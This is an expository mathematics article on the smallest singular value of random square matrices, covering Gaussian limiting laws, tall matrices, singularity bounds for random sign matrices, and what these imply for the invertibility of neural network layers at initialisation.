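# The smallest singular value of random square matrices, and why random deep networks are almost surely injective at initialisation

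## Singular values, injectivity and random initial weights

The smallest singular value of a matrix, written σ_min, is the least factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a square matrix, it is zero exactly when the matrix is singular, meaning it sends some nonzero vector to zero and has no inverse. Interest in its size for random matrices goes back to John von Neumann and his associates, who used random matrices to test early algorithms for inverting large matrices by computer. Engineers also use random matrices as the initial weights of neural networks, before training. A function is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs, so that the output determines the input. Whether an untrained network is injective, and how far apart it keeps different inputs, depends largely on the smallest singular values of its random weight matrices.

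### Layers and their starting weights

A layer takes a vector x of n numbers and returns φ(Wx + b), where W is the weight matrix, b is a vector of biases, and φ is the activation, a fixed function that acts on each coordinate separately. Common activations are tanh and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A square layer has as many outputs as inputs, so W is n × n. Initialisation sets the starting values of W and b, which training then adjusts.

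Most schemes draw the weights independently, with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/n. Each coordinate of Wx is a sum of n terms and has variance v|x|², where v is the variance of each weight and |x| is the length of x. The expected squared length of Wx is therefore nv|x|², so v = 1/n preserves a vector's length on average, while v = 1 would increase it by a factor of about √n at every layer. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, carried this calculation through many layers. The common scheme at the time, uniform weights between −1/√n and 1/√n, has nv = 1/3, and the gradients used in training shrink as they pass back through the layers. The variance must be one over the number of inputs to keep the forward signal constant, and one over the number of outputs to keep the gradients constant. Glorot and Bengio proposed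 two over the sum of both numbers as a compromise, which meets both requirements when the layer is square.

Software libraries now offer this scheme and several related ones. PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) lists Gaussian and uniform versions, while Keras' *Layer weight initializers* mostly uses truncated Gaussians, redrawing any value more than two standard deviations from the mean. According to PyTorch's *Linear*, the older recipe is still the library's default for the weights and biases of an ordinary layer.

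| Scheme | Distribution of each weight | Variance in an n × n layer |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | uniform on ±1/√n | 1/(3n) |
| LeCun | uniform or truncated Gaussian | 1/n |
| Glorot (Xavier) | uniform, Gaussian or truncated Gaussian | 1/n |
| He (Kaiming), for ReLU | uniform, Gaussian or truncated Gaussian | 2/n |

If we idealise the weights as real numbers, they have a joint density in all these schemes. This is a function on the n²-dimensional space of matrices whose integral over any region is the probability that the weight matrix lies in that region. The existence of a density is enough to make the matrix almost surely invertible, but estimating the size of σ_min is harder.

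### What singular values measure

A square matrix A carries the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The singular values of A are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. As Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, put it, the smallest and largest are the best constants in the inequality

σ_min |x| ≤ |Ax| ≤ σ_max |x| for all x.

Since Ax − Ay = A(x − y), the same inequality applies to distances. A maps two inputs at distance d to outputs at least σ_min·d apart, and some pair attains this bound. If A is invertible, σ_min is also one over the largest factor by which A⁻¹ stretches a vector. The definitions also apply to a tall matrix, one with more rows than columns, which has full rank when it sends no nonzero vector to zero.

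The matrix A with rows (1.05, 0.95) and (−0.95, −1.05) sends (1, 1) to (2, −2), a stretch by a factor of 2, and (1, −1) to (0.1, 0.1), a stretch by a factor of 0.1. The two input directions are perpendicular and so are their images, so the images lie along the axes of the ellipse that A makes from the unit circle. Hence σ_max = 2 and σ_min = 0.1. The eigenvalues of A are about ±0.447, so they do not give the least stretch.

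The condition number is the ratio σ_max/σ_min, here 20. It determines how much relative errors can grow when recovering the input from the output. Suppose the true input is (1, 1), so the output is (2, −2), but the output is measured as (2.1, −1.9), an error of 5 per cent of its length. Solving for the input then gives (2, 0), which is off by 100 per cent. More generally, Tikhomirov (2022), in *Quantitative invertibility of non-Hermitian random matrices*, recalls that small relative errors of size δ in a linear system change its solution by a relative amount of order at most δ times the condition number.

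σ_min is also the distance from A to the nearest singular matrix, if one measures a change E to the matrix by its largest stretch. The proof has two halves.

- No smaller change is enough. If A + E is singular, some unit vector x satisfies (A + E)x = 0. Then |Ex| = |Ax| ≥ σ_min, so E stretches x by at least σ_min.
- A change of exactly this size is enough. Let v be a unit vector with the least stretch, and write Av = σ_min·u with u a unit vector. Subtract from A the matrix σ_min·uvᵀ, which sends v to σ_min·u and every vector perpendicular to v to zero. The result sends v to zero.

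In the example, the subtraction changes each entry by 0.05 and leaves the singular matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Rounding the entries of A to whole numbers would give the same matrix.

### Why a random square matrix is invertible

An n × n matrix is singular exactly when its determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the n² entries; for a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) it is ad − bc. This polynomial is nonzero for every n, because the identity matrix has determinant 1. So the singular matrices form the zero set of a nonzero polynomial, and we still have to show that such a set has volume zero.

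In the 2 × 2 case, once a, b and c are fixed with a nonzero, only d = bc/a makes the matrix singular. The general proof that the zero set of a nonzero polynomial has volume zero is by induction on the number of variables. *Lower bounds on the measure of the support of positive and negative parts of trigonometric polynomials* (2023) gives this proof for points on a torus, and the same steps work in ordinary space. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots, which have total length zero. With more variables, write the polynomial in powers of the last variable z, as p₀ + p₁z + … + p_N z^N, where the coefficients are polynomials in the other variables and p_N is not identically zero. By induction, p_N vanishes only on a set of volume zero. For every other choice of the earlier variables, the polynomial in z is nonzero and has at most N roots. So almost every line parallel to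 the z-axis meets the zero set in a set of length zero, and integrating over the lines (Fubini's theorem) gives volume zero.

If the entries have a joint density, the probability that the matrix is singular is the integral of that density over the set of singular matrices. This set has volume zero, so the integral is zero and the matrix is invertible almost surely, meaning with probability one. The entries do not need to be independent or Gaussian, or to have a particular variance.

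Networks with smooth activations need a more general version of the same fact, because their outputs are no longer polynomials in the weights. The outputs are often real-analytic, meaning that they equal a convergent power series near every point. *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function* (Mityagin, 2015) gives a two-page proof for this case, written because other authors had trouble finding one to cite. If the function is not identically zero, then at each of its zeros some partial derivative (possibly the function itself) is zero while the gradient of that derivative is not. Every zero therefore lies on one of countably many smooth surfaces of dimension one less than the space, and these have no volume. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) applies this fact with a transformer's parameters in place of the matrix entries.

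### Where the argument stops

Although the set of singular matrices has volume zero, a distribution that puts positive probability on single points can still produce a singular matrix with positive probability. Let the entries of a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant ad − bc be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Then ad and bc are also independent random signs, so they are equal half the time, and the matrix is singular with probability 1/2. For large matrices of random signs, the probability is far smaller but never zero. Setting some entries to exactly zero can also make a matrix singular with positive probability. PyTorch's sparse initialiser sets a chosen fraction of each column to zero. In a 10 × 10 matrix with one zero per column in a random position, all ten zeros land in the same row about once in a billion draws, which makes the matrix singular.

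Every matrix stored in a computer is of this discrete kind. A sixteen-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so each weight takes some exact value with positive probability. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the transformer theorem to output distributions, also notes that parameters and activations in practice have finite precision. The density argument strictly applies only to an idealised network with real-number weights.

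Even over the real numbers, a random matrix can be invertible with probability one and still be arbitrarily close to singular. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise of size 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to each entry of the all-ones matrix. The entries of the result have a joint density, so it is almost surely invertible. But its distance from the all-ones matrix, which is singular, is of order 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so σ_min is at most of that order, and the two matrices are indistinguishable in ordinary computer arithmetic.

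The absolute value of the determinant is not a substitute for σ_min either, because it is the product of all the singular values, and a product of many moderate numbers can be tiny. A 100 × 100 matrix that shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length has a determinant of absolute value 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but its condition number is 1, the best possible.

### Four senses of "injective"

Injectivity is defined relative to a set of inputs. The broadest claim is injectivity on all of ℝⁿ, the space of vectors of n real numbers. An invertible matrix is injective on ℝⁿ, and the map remains injective if we add a bias and apply a one-to-one activation such as tanh.

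Injectivity on a finite or countable set of inputs is far weaker than injectivity on the whole input space. A language model has only finitely many possible inputs, because its prompts use a finite vocabulary and have a maximum length. As an example of how weak the property can be, draw a random vector w in the plane from a density and map each point x to the number w·x. This map is not injective on the plane, since it sends every line perpendicular to w to a single value, but it is almost surely injective on the points with rational coordinates. Two different points x and y have the same output only if w is perpendicular to x − y, which means that w lies on a particular line through the origin. This has probability zero for each pair, and there are only countably many pairs of rational points.

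In this example, inputs that are at least 1 apart can have outputs arbitrarily close together. The (M + 1)² points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to M have outputs in an interval of length M(|w₁| + |w₂|), so at least two of these outputs must be within (|w₁| + |w₂|)/(M + 2) of each other. This bound tends to zero as M grows.

A function f has a positive lower Lipschitz constant if there is a number c > 0 such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≥ c|x − y| for all pairs of inputs. Such a function can't map well-separated inputs to arbitrarily close outputs. For an injective matrix, the largest such c is σ_min. A nonlinear function can be injective on the whole real line and have no such constant. For example, tanh is injective, but its values at 10 and 11 differ by only about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the difference between tanh(x) and tanh(x + 1) tends to zero as x grows.

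Rounding can destroy injectivity. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) and tanh(11) both round to 1, even though tanh is injective. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so no network on a real computer can be injective on all of ℝⁿ. On a restricted set of inputs, a lower Lipschitz constant c still gives a usable guarantee. Suppose the outputs have n coordinates and each is rounded to a multiple of h. If two inputs in the set are more than h√n/c apart, their outputs differ by more than h in some coordinate, so they stay distinct after rounding. Rounding inside the network needs a separate analysis.

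### Countable and uncountable unions

Proofs of almost sure injectivity often begin by showing that a fixed pair of distinct inputs collides with probability zero. The probability that at least one of countably many events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. So if there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any of them collides is also zero.

With uncountably many pairs of inputs, a collision can be certain even if each fixed pair of distinct inputs collides with probability zero. This happens for the map from x to w·x on the plane, where w is random, because for every w there are distinct points whose difference is perpendicular to w, and those points collide. The colliding pairs depend on w, so a countable list of pairs fixed in advance almost surely contains none of them. This problem does not arise for a random square matrix, because any collision requires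 the determinant to be zero, so one event covers every pair. Proofs of injectivity on all of ℝⁿ need some similar way to handle all pairs at once, but proofs for a finite set of prompts do not.

The distinction also matters for rounding, because collisions after rounding have positive probability and the sum of these probabilities over all pairs is no longer zero. A million inputs form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If each pair collided with probability 10⁻¹², the expected number of collisions would be about one half.

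### The two scalings

For an n × n matrix with independent entries of mean zero and variance 1, σ_min is typically of order n^(-1/2) and σ_max of order n^(1/2), so the condition number is typically of order n. Von Neumann and Herman Goldstine predicted this from heuristics and experiments. Proofs came much later, first for Gaussian entries, where the exact distribution of σ_min is known, and then for much more general entries.

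Neural networks instead use variance of order 1/n, which amounts to dividing the matrix by √n, up to a constant. This shrinks all singular values by the same factor, so the condition number is unchanged. At variance 1/n, the largest singular value is of order 1 and the smallest is of order 1/n. Cook (2017), in *Selected Topics from the Geometric Theory of Random Matrices*, gives a quick reason to expect the smallest to be of this order. At this variance, the n singular values spread over the interval from 0 to 2. If they are roughly evenly spaced, neighbours are about 1/n apart, and the smallest should be about that far from zero. Cook points out that this is only a heuristic, since the limiting law for the bulk of the singular values does not control individual ones at the edge.

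In a square layer of width n = 4,096, σ_min is of order 1/64 if the entries have unit variance and of order 1/4,096 if they have variance 1/n. These figures describe only the direction that the matrix stretches least. With Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, two inputs that differ along that direction come out thousands of times closer together than they went in. For two inputs chosen before the weights are drawn, the earlier calculation of lengths applies to their difference, and the matrix almost always preserves their distance to within a few per cent.

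## A square Gaussian matrix: the exact distribution of its smallest singular value

The prediction that σ_min is of order n^(-1/2) began as a working assumption in a study of rounding errors. In *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, von Neumann and Goldstine (1947) bounded the error when a computer inverts a matrix by elimination. Their bounds depend on the largest and smallest singular values, which one rarely knows in advance, so they used Valentine Bargmann's statistics for random matrices. According to these, the condition number is about n with probability close to 1. Allowing a safety factor of 10, they concluded that inverting a 150 × 150 matrix usually loses at most about 12 decimal digits of precision.

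Four decades later, Smale (1985), in *On the Efficiency of Algorithms of Analysis*, discussed the average logarithm of the condition number. In base 10, this logarithm is roughly the number of decimal digits one can lose when solving a linear system. For Gaussian matrices, he wrote the average as an integral over all possible sets of singular values. He also made a specific conjecture about the size of σ_min. In 1988, Alan Edelman found the limiting distribution of σ_min.

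### The limiting law

Let A be an n × n matrix whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. Tao and Vu (2009), in *Random Matrices*, state Edelman's theorem for nσ_min². Taking square roots turns it into

P(√n σ_min ≤ t) → 1 − exp(−t − t²/2) as n → ∞, for every fixed t ≥ 0.

So √n σ_min has a limiting distribution on the positive numbers, with median 0.545 and mean about 0.656. Ninety per cent of the probability lies between 0.05 and 1.64. For small t the right-hand side is approximately t − t³/3, so the chance that σ_min is at least a thousand times smaller than n^(-1/2) is about one in a thousand. Tao and Vu compared the limiting distribution with 150,000 simulated matrices of size 100 × 100, and the two curves nearly coincided.

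A limit alone does not control a matrix of fixed size, especially for values of t that shrink as n grows. But for Gaussian entries there is also a bound that holds for every n and every ε ≥ 0:

P(σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) ≤ ε.

Stanisław Szarek studied the opposite tail, in which σ_min is unusually large. *Small ball probability for the condition number of random matrices* (2019) recounts his result that the probability that σ_min ≥ t/√n lies between exp(−Ct²) and exp(−ct²) once t exceeds some constant, where C and c do not depend on n. A Gaussian matrix is therefore very unlikely to be much better conditioned than usual. By contrast, the probability that σ_min ≤ ε/√n falls only in proportion to ε.

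The limiting law also settles how good the old rules of thumb were. For large n, σ_max is close to 2√n, so the condition number κ is close to 2n divided by √n σ_min. It follows that

P(κ < xn) → exp(−2/x − 2/x²).

Setting x = 1 shows that the condition number is below n, the supposed typical value, with probability only about 0.02. Setting x = 10 shows that it is below 10n with probability about 0.80, though von Neumann and Goldstine had treated this as almost certain. *Random matrix theory* (Edelman and Rao, 2005) compares these probabilities with the original claims. Those claims had the right order of magnitude but overstated the chance that the condition number is below 10n.

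Another of von Neumann's rules gave the expected condition number as about n, but the true expectation is infinite, because the probability that κ exceeds xn is about 2/x for large x, which falls too slowly for a finite mean. The logarithm does have a finite mean, so Smale's question has a useful answer. As n grows, the average natural logarithm of κ approaches log n + 1.537. At n = 150, the average loss is 2.8 decimal digits. The estimate of 12 digits was much higher partly because it was based on worst-case rounding errors. Von Neumann and Goldstine noted that a probabilistic treatment of the errors would have lowered the estimate by several digits.

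### Why the Gaussian case has an exact solution

The joint density of the n² entries of A is a constant times exp(−½ Σ a_ij²). The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the density depends only on the singular values. Rotating the inputs or the outputs therefore leaves the distribution of A unchanged.

Every square matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values, and U and V are orthogonal (they preserve lengths). To find the joint law of the singular values, one changes variables from the entries of A to U, Σ and V. The change of variables introduces a factor that measures how volumes transform, and Edelman and Rao list this factor for all the standard matrix factorisations. Since the Gaussian density does not involve U or V, these integrate out to a constant, leaving the joint density

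constant × ∏ |σ_i² − σ_j²| × exp(−½ Σ σ_i²),

where the product runs over all pairs i < j. This is the density in Smale's integral. With most other entry distributions, the density of the matrix also depends on U and V, and no such formula is available.

The density vanishes when two singular values coincide, so they are unlikely to be very close together. But it has no factor that vanishes when a single singular value approaches zero. The probability that σ_min lies below a small number s is therefore proportional to s, as in the bound above.

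Edelman obtained the law of σ_min by integrating the other n − 1 singular values out of this joint density. *The Smallest Singular Value of a Random Sign Matrix* (He and Cheng, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that avoids this integration. It starts from W = AAᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of A. So σ_min > s exactly when W − s²I is positive definite, that is, when all its eigenvalues are positive.

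For a square Gaussian matrix, W has a density proportional to det(W)^(-1/2) exp(−½ tr W) on the positive definite matrices, where tr W is the sum of the diagonal entries. To find the probability that σ_min > s, write W = W′ + s²I and integrate over all positive definite W′. The exponential contributes a factor exp(−ns²/2), and comparing the shifted determinant with the original one gives

P(σ_min > s) = exp(−ns²/2) · E[det(I + s²W⁻¹)^(-1/2)].

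A Gaussian integral removes the determinant. If z is a vector of n independent standard Gaussians, also independent of A, then the expectation on the right equals E[exp(−½ s² zᵀW⁻¹z)]. By rotation invariance, only the length of z matters, so we can turn z to point along the last coordinate axis. Then zᵀW⁻¹z becomes |z|² times the last diagonal entry of W⁻¹, which is one over the squared distance from the last row of A to the span of the other rows.

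That distance has the distribution of |g|, where g is a single standard Gaussian. The remaining expectation over g has a closed form, E[exp(−a²/(2g²))] = exp(−a), which we apply with a = s|z|. Setting s = t/√n gives a formula that is exact for every n:

P(√n σ_min > t) = exp(−t²/2) · E[exp(−t|z|/√n)].

For n = 1 the matrix is a single Gaussian number, and the formula reduces to the probability that its absolute value exceeds t. As n grows, |z|/√n concentrates around 1, so the right-hand side tends to exp(−t − t²/2), which proves Edelman's limit.

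The same formula proves the bound for fixed n. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average length of z is at most √n. So the right-hand side is at least exp(−t − t²/2), and the probability that √n σ_min ≤ t is at most 1 − exp(−t − t²/2), which is at most t. For every n, a Gaussian matrix is therefore slightly less likely to be nearly singular than the limiting law predicts. For small t the probability is about t(1 − 1/(4n)), which at n = 100 is a quarter of one per cent below the limiting value.

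Szarek's estimate follows too, with explicit constants. The expectation in the formula is at most 1, so the probability that √n σ_min > t lies between exp(−t − t²/2) and exp(−t²/2). For t ≥ 1 the lower bound is at least exp(−3t²/2).

### A simpler argument that loses a factor of n

For Gaussian entries, an argument of a few lines also bounds σ_min from below without using the joint density. Cook presents it as a first attempt at a harder theorem for random signs.

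Let X₁, …, X_n be the columns of A, and let d_i be the distance from X_i to the span of the other columns. For any unit vector u, the vector Au is the sum of the columns weighted by the coordinates of u. Every term except u_iX_i lies in the span of the other columns, so Au is at distance |u_i|d_i from that span, and |Au| ≥ |u_i|d_i. Since the squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, at least one coordinate has absolute value at least 1/√n. Therefore

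σ_min ≥ n^(-1/2) · min(d₁, …, d_n).

The other columns almost surely span a hyperplane. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Then d_i = |v·X_i|, and v is independent of X_i because it depends only on the other columns. The product v·X_i is then a standard Gaussian, whatever the direction of v. The density of a standard Gaussian is at most 1/√(2π), so the probability that d_i ≤ ε is at most √(2/π)·ε, or about 0.8ε. If σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2), at least one of the n distances is at most ε, and adding the probabilities gives

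P(σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) ≤ 0.8 nε.

The exact bound is ε, so this argument loses a factor of about 0.8n. ε must be well below 1/n for the right-hand side to be small, so the argument guarantees only that σ_min is of order n^(-3/2) or larger, whereas its true order is n^(-1/2).

Almost all of the loss comes from adding the probabilities, because the distances tend to be small together. Let v now be the unit vector that A stretches least, and suppose σ_min = ε n^(-1/2). The inequality |Av| ≥ |v_i|d_i gives d_i ≤ σ_min/|v_i| for every column. By rotation invariance, the direction of v is uniformly random, so for large n about half of its coordinates exceed 0.67/√n in absolute value. For each of these, d_i is at most 1.5ε. A single nearly singular matrix therefore has around n/2 columns close to the span of the others, and it contributes to around n/2 terms of the sum. Averaging over the columns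 removes the lost factor and also works for non-Gaussian entries.

### A layer of width 4,096

With Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the median of σ_min is 0.545/n and σ_max is close to 2. For a square layer of width 4,096, the limiting law gives the values below. Each condition number uses the σ_min in its row.

| Percentile of σ_min | σ_min | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 160,000 |
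| 50th (median) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 15,000 |
| 95th | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 5,000 |

He initialisation multiplies σ_min by √2 and leaves the condition number unchanged. The limiting law for large widths also holds for uniform and truncated Gaussian weights.

The chance that σ_min falls below 10⁻⁹ is about 4,096 × 10⁻⁹, or four in a million. The column argument gives an upper bound of 1.3 per cent for the same event. If a network has a hundred independent layers of this kind, the exact distribution implies that about one initialisation in 2,400 has a layer with σ_min below 10⁻⁹. The column argument gives no useful bound for the whole network, since a hundred times 1.3 per cent is more than 1.

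In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. With a condition number of 15,000, recovering the layer's input from its rounded output can then give a relative error of order 0.1 per cent. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks, the rounding error can reach 0.4 per cent. Multiplying this by 15,000 gives far more than 1, so the condition number no longer guarantees any accuracy.

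### Tall matrices

If the layer has m outputs and n inputs, with m > n, its weight matrix is tall, and the change-of-variables formula contains an additional factor σ_i^(m−n) for each singular value. The joint density therefore vanishes when any singular value approaches zero, and the probability that σ_min < s is proportional to s^(m−n+1) for small s. The probability that a column lies within distance s of the span of the other columns has the same exponent. There are m − n + 1 directions perpendicular to that span, compared with one for a square matrix, and the column's Gaussian components in all of them must be small for the distance to be small.

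*Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* gives explicit bounds of this form for all m and n of at least 2. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and one extra output, they imply that the condition number exceeds 2 × 10⁹ with probability below 2 in 100 billion. For the square layer, that probability is about four in a million. Even with the extra output, the smallest singular value of a typical layer is still of order 1/n.

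A much larger change comes from making the layer wider by a fixed proportion. As Rudelson and Vershynin recount, Jack Silverstein proved for Gaussian entries, and Bai and Yin for general ones, that with unit variance

σ_min ≈ √m − √n and σ_max ≈ √m + √n

when m and n grow with a fixed ratio. More precisely, after division by √m, the difference between the two sides tends to zero almost surely. Bai and Yin assumed that the entries have a finite fourth moment, but later work showed that mean zero and unit variance are enough for σ_min. For a square matrix the formula gives σ_min ≈ 0, which is correct at this scale but leaves the order n^(-1/2) undetermined.

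The expansion ratio of a layer is its number of outputs divided by its number of inputs, n. With variance 1/n, the limits are as follows.

| Expansion ratio | σ_min | σ_max | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 2.41 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These values do not grow with the width, unlike the condition number of a square layer. For Gaussian entries with unit variance, there are also guarantees at fixed size. Yehoram Gordon proved that the expected σ_min is at least √m − √n and the expected σ_max is at most √m + √n. Changing the matrix entries by a total Euclidean distance r changes each singular value by at most r, and a function of many Gaussian variables that changes this slowly is close to its mean with high probability. Rudelson and Vershynin give the resulting inequality: with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2), all the singular values lie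 between √m − √n − t and √m + √n + t.

For 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, √n = 64 and √m = 128. With t = 6, every singular value lies between 58 and 198, except with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The layer's condition number is then below 3.5, compared with a median of about 15,000 for the square layer.

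## A matrix of random signs: how often it is singular

Let each entry of an n × n matrix be +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. For n = 2, as the determinant ad − bc showed, half of the 16 possible matrices are singular. For n from 3 to 8, more than half are. The exact counts in OEIS's *Number of singular n X n (-1,1)-matrices*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of integer sequences, give these shares:

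| n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 50% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 65.6% | 62.7% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

A random sign matrix of size n is singular with the same probability as a random matrix of zeros and ones of size n − 1. Flipping the signs of some rows and columns turns any sign matrix into one whose first row and first column consist of ones, without affecting whether it is singular. Subtracting the first row from the others then leaves a block of size n − 1 that is −2 times a matrix of zeros and ones, and the whole matrix is singular exactly when this block is.

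### Equal and opposite rows

Two given rows are equal with probability 2^(-n), because n independent pairs of signs must all match, and they are opposite with the same probability. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rows and as many pairs of columns. The expected number of equal or opposite pairs is therefore

2n(n − 1)2^(-n), or about 2n²2^(-n).

The probability that at least one such pair exists is slightly smaller, since several pairs can occur together. Any two of these coincidences occur together with probability at most 2·4^(-n), and there are about 2n⁴ ways to choose two of them, so the correction is at most of order n⁴4^(-n), which is negligible for large n. The matrix is therefore singular with probability at least (2 + o(1))n²2^(-n), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. Mathematicians long conjectured that this is also the true probability, which would mean that a large singular sign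 matrix almost always has two equal or opposite rows or columns.

The small cases do not yet follow this pattern. At n = 9 the expected number of equal or opposite pairs is 0.28, well below the true probability of 0.45. Relations among four rows or four columns account for much of the difference. For example, the sum of the first two rows may equal the sum of the next two. Any given relation of this type among rows holds in one column with probability 6/16, and so in all n columns with probability (3/8)^n. Over all choices of rows or columns and signs, the expected number of such relations at n = 9 is 0.30, close to the 0.28 for pairs. At n = 30 it is less than 5 per cent of the expected number of pairs, and at n = 50 about 0.04 per cent.

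### The first upper bounds

An upper bound must account for every other way the rows could be dependent. *On the determinant of (0,1) matrices* (Komlós, 1967) proved that the share of singular matrices tends to zero. *Small ball probability, Inverse theorems, and applications* (Nguyen and Vu, 2013) outlines a short proof that adds the rows one at a time. The matrix is singular only if some row lies in the span of the rows before it. A subspace of dimension d contains at most 2^d sign vectors, because some set of d coordinates determines every vector in it. The next row therefore lies in the span of the first d rows with probability at most 2^(d−n). This bound is tiny for most rows but equals 1/2 for the last one, and the sum over all rows is almost 1.

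For the last rows, about log log n of them, the proof uses the randomness of the earlier rows. Let v be a nonzero vector perpendicular to all the earlier rows. With high probability v has more than (log n)/10 nonzero coordinates. Otherwise, some earlier row would match the signs of v on all its nonzero coordinates, and its product with v would be positive. The next row x can lie in the span of the earlier rows only if v·x = 0. Paul Erdős had shown that a sum of k nonzero numbers with random signs takes any given value with probability at most about 1/√k. So each of the last rows lies in the span of the rows before it with a probability that tends to zero, and there are so few of these rows that the sum of their probabilities also tends to zero.

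Komlós later improved the bound to order 1/√n. Erdős's inequality alone cannot give a better bound, because if all coordinates of v are equal and n is even, then v·x = 0 with probability about 0.8/√n. A smaller bound requires proving that the vector perpendicular to a random hyperplane rarely has such a regular form.

Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi (1995), in *On the probability that a random ±1-matrix is singular*, gave the first exponential bound, 0.999^n. They sort hyperplanes by the share of sign vectors each contains, and treat three ranges of that share separately.

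- If the share is at most α^n, the hyperplanes together contribute at most nα^n. Some n − 1 of the rows already determine the hyperplane, and the remaining row must land in it.
- If the share is at least 100/√n, Erdős's inequality implies that the perpendicular vector has at most n/2 nonzero coordinates. Direct counting shows that these hyperplanes contribute at most about n²2^(-n).
- For shares in between, the proof compares a row of signs with a "lazy" row, whose entries are 0 with probability 1 − μ and ±1 otherwise. Lazy rows lie in these hyperplanes more often, by a constant factor. Replacing a fixed fraction of the rows by lazy ones makes each hyperplane exponentially more likely to be the span. But the new probabilities still add up to at most 1, so the original ones must have had an exponentially small sum.

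A lazy row is entirely zero with probability (1 − μ)^n, and the comparison doesn't help with hyperplanes whose share is smaller than this. The method therefore can't give a bound below (1 − μ)^n, and Kahn and colleagues had to take μ below 0.01.

### Raising the share of nonzero entries

Tao and Vu (2004), in *On random ±1 matrices*, improved the bound to 0.939^n. A larger step, to (3/4 + o(1))^n, came with Tao and Vu, in *On the singularity probability of random Bernoulli matrices*, who raised μ almost to 1/4. The comparison between signs and lazy entries depends on the inequality

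|cos x| ≤ (1 − μ) + μ cos 2x,

in which cos x is the Fourier transform of a random sign and the right-hand side that of a lazy entry (with x doubled). The value 1/4 is the largest μ for which this holds for every x. At this value, lazy rows no longer gain a useful factor on every hyperplane. Tao and Vu used additive combinatorics to show that the exceptional hyperplanes have a very rigid structure, and that there are few enough of them to count directly.

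Squaring the cosine allows a larger μ, because cos²x = 1/2 + (1/2)cos 2x. Bourgain, Vu and Wood therefore took μ = 1/2 in *On the singularity probability of discrete random matrices* (2009). The squaring introduces a square root in the final bound, which for signs is (1/√2 + o(1))^n. Matrices whose entries are lazy with μ = 1/2 don't need the squaring, so the method gives (1/2 + o(1))^n. This is the correct exponential rate, since a given row of such a matrix is zero with probability 2^(-n).

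### Inversion of randomness

Tikhomirov (2018), in *Singularity of random Bernoulli matrices*, proved that an n × n matrix of random signs is singular with probability (1/2 + o(1))^n, which is the correct rate. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to the first n − 1 columns. A separate, standard argument handles the case where v is close to a vector with few nonzero coordinates. In the remaining case, the problem is to bound the probability that the last column is also perpendicular to v. Call v bad at scale T if the sum of its coordinates with random signs lands in some interval of length T with probability well above T. One has to show that v is almost never bad at any scale much larger than 2^(-n).

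Tikhomirov rounded the bad vectors at scale T to points of a grid, in a region that contains about (C/T)^n grid points for some constant C. A bad vector at this scale is nearly perpendicular to n − 1 independent columns with probability at most about (CT)^(n−1). Multiplying this probability by the number of grid points in the region gives roughly C^(2n)/T, which is far more than 1, so the argument works only if bad points make up a very small fraction of the grid points there.

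Earlier proofs, such as Rudelson and Vershynin's, estimated the number of bad vectors by describing their arithmetic structure. Tikhomirov instead chose a grid point at random and asked how likely it is to be bad. This turns a question about random signs with fixed coefficients into one about random coefficients, which is why he called the method inversion of randomness. For any constant M, the chance that the point is bad is below e^(-Mn) once n is large enough, and a large M outweighs the factor C^(2n). The estimate holds only for T above (1/2 + ε)^n, for any fixed ε > 0, and this limits the final bound to (1/2 + ε)^n. The proof also bounds the chance that σ_min is small but not zero.

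### Exact formulas, first for unequal probabilities

A bound of the form (1/2 + o(1))^n can hide any factor that grows more slowly than every exponential, including n². Jain, Sah and Sawhney (2020), in *Singularity of discrete random matrices*, removed this uncertainty for every distribution on finitely many values that does not give all of them the same probability. If ξ and ξ′ are two independent entries, the probability that the matrix is singular is

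2n P(ξ = 0)^n + n(n − 1)[P(ξ = ξ′)^n + P(ξ = −ξ′)^n],

with an exponentially small relative error in the second term. The first term counts zero rows and columns, and the second counts equal and opposite pairs.

Suppose each entry is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Two entries are equal with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so two given rows or columns are equal with probability 0.58^n. Such a match is the most likely cause of singularity, and there are about n² pairs, so the matrix is singular with probability about n²·0.58^n. The best earlier bound, from Bourgain and colleagues, was about 0.84^n. If the entries are 1 with probability below one half, the most likely cause is a row or column of zeros.

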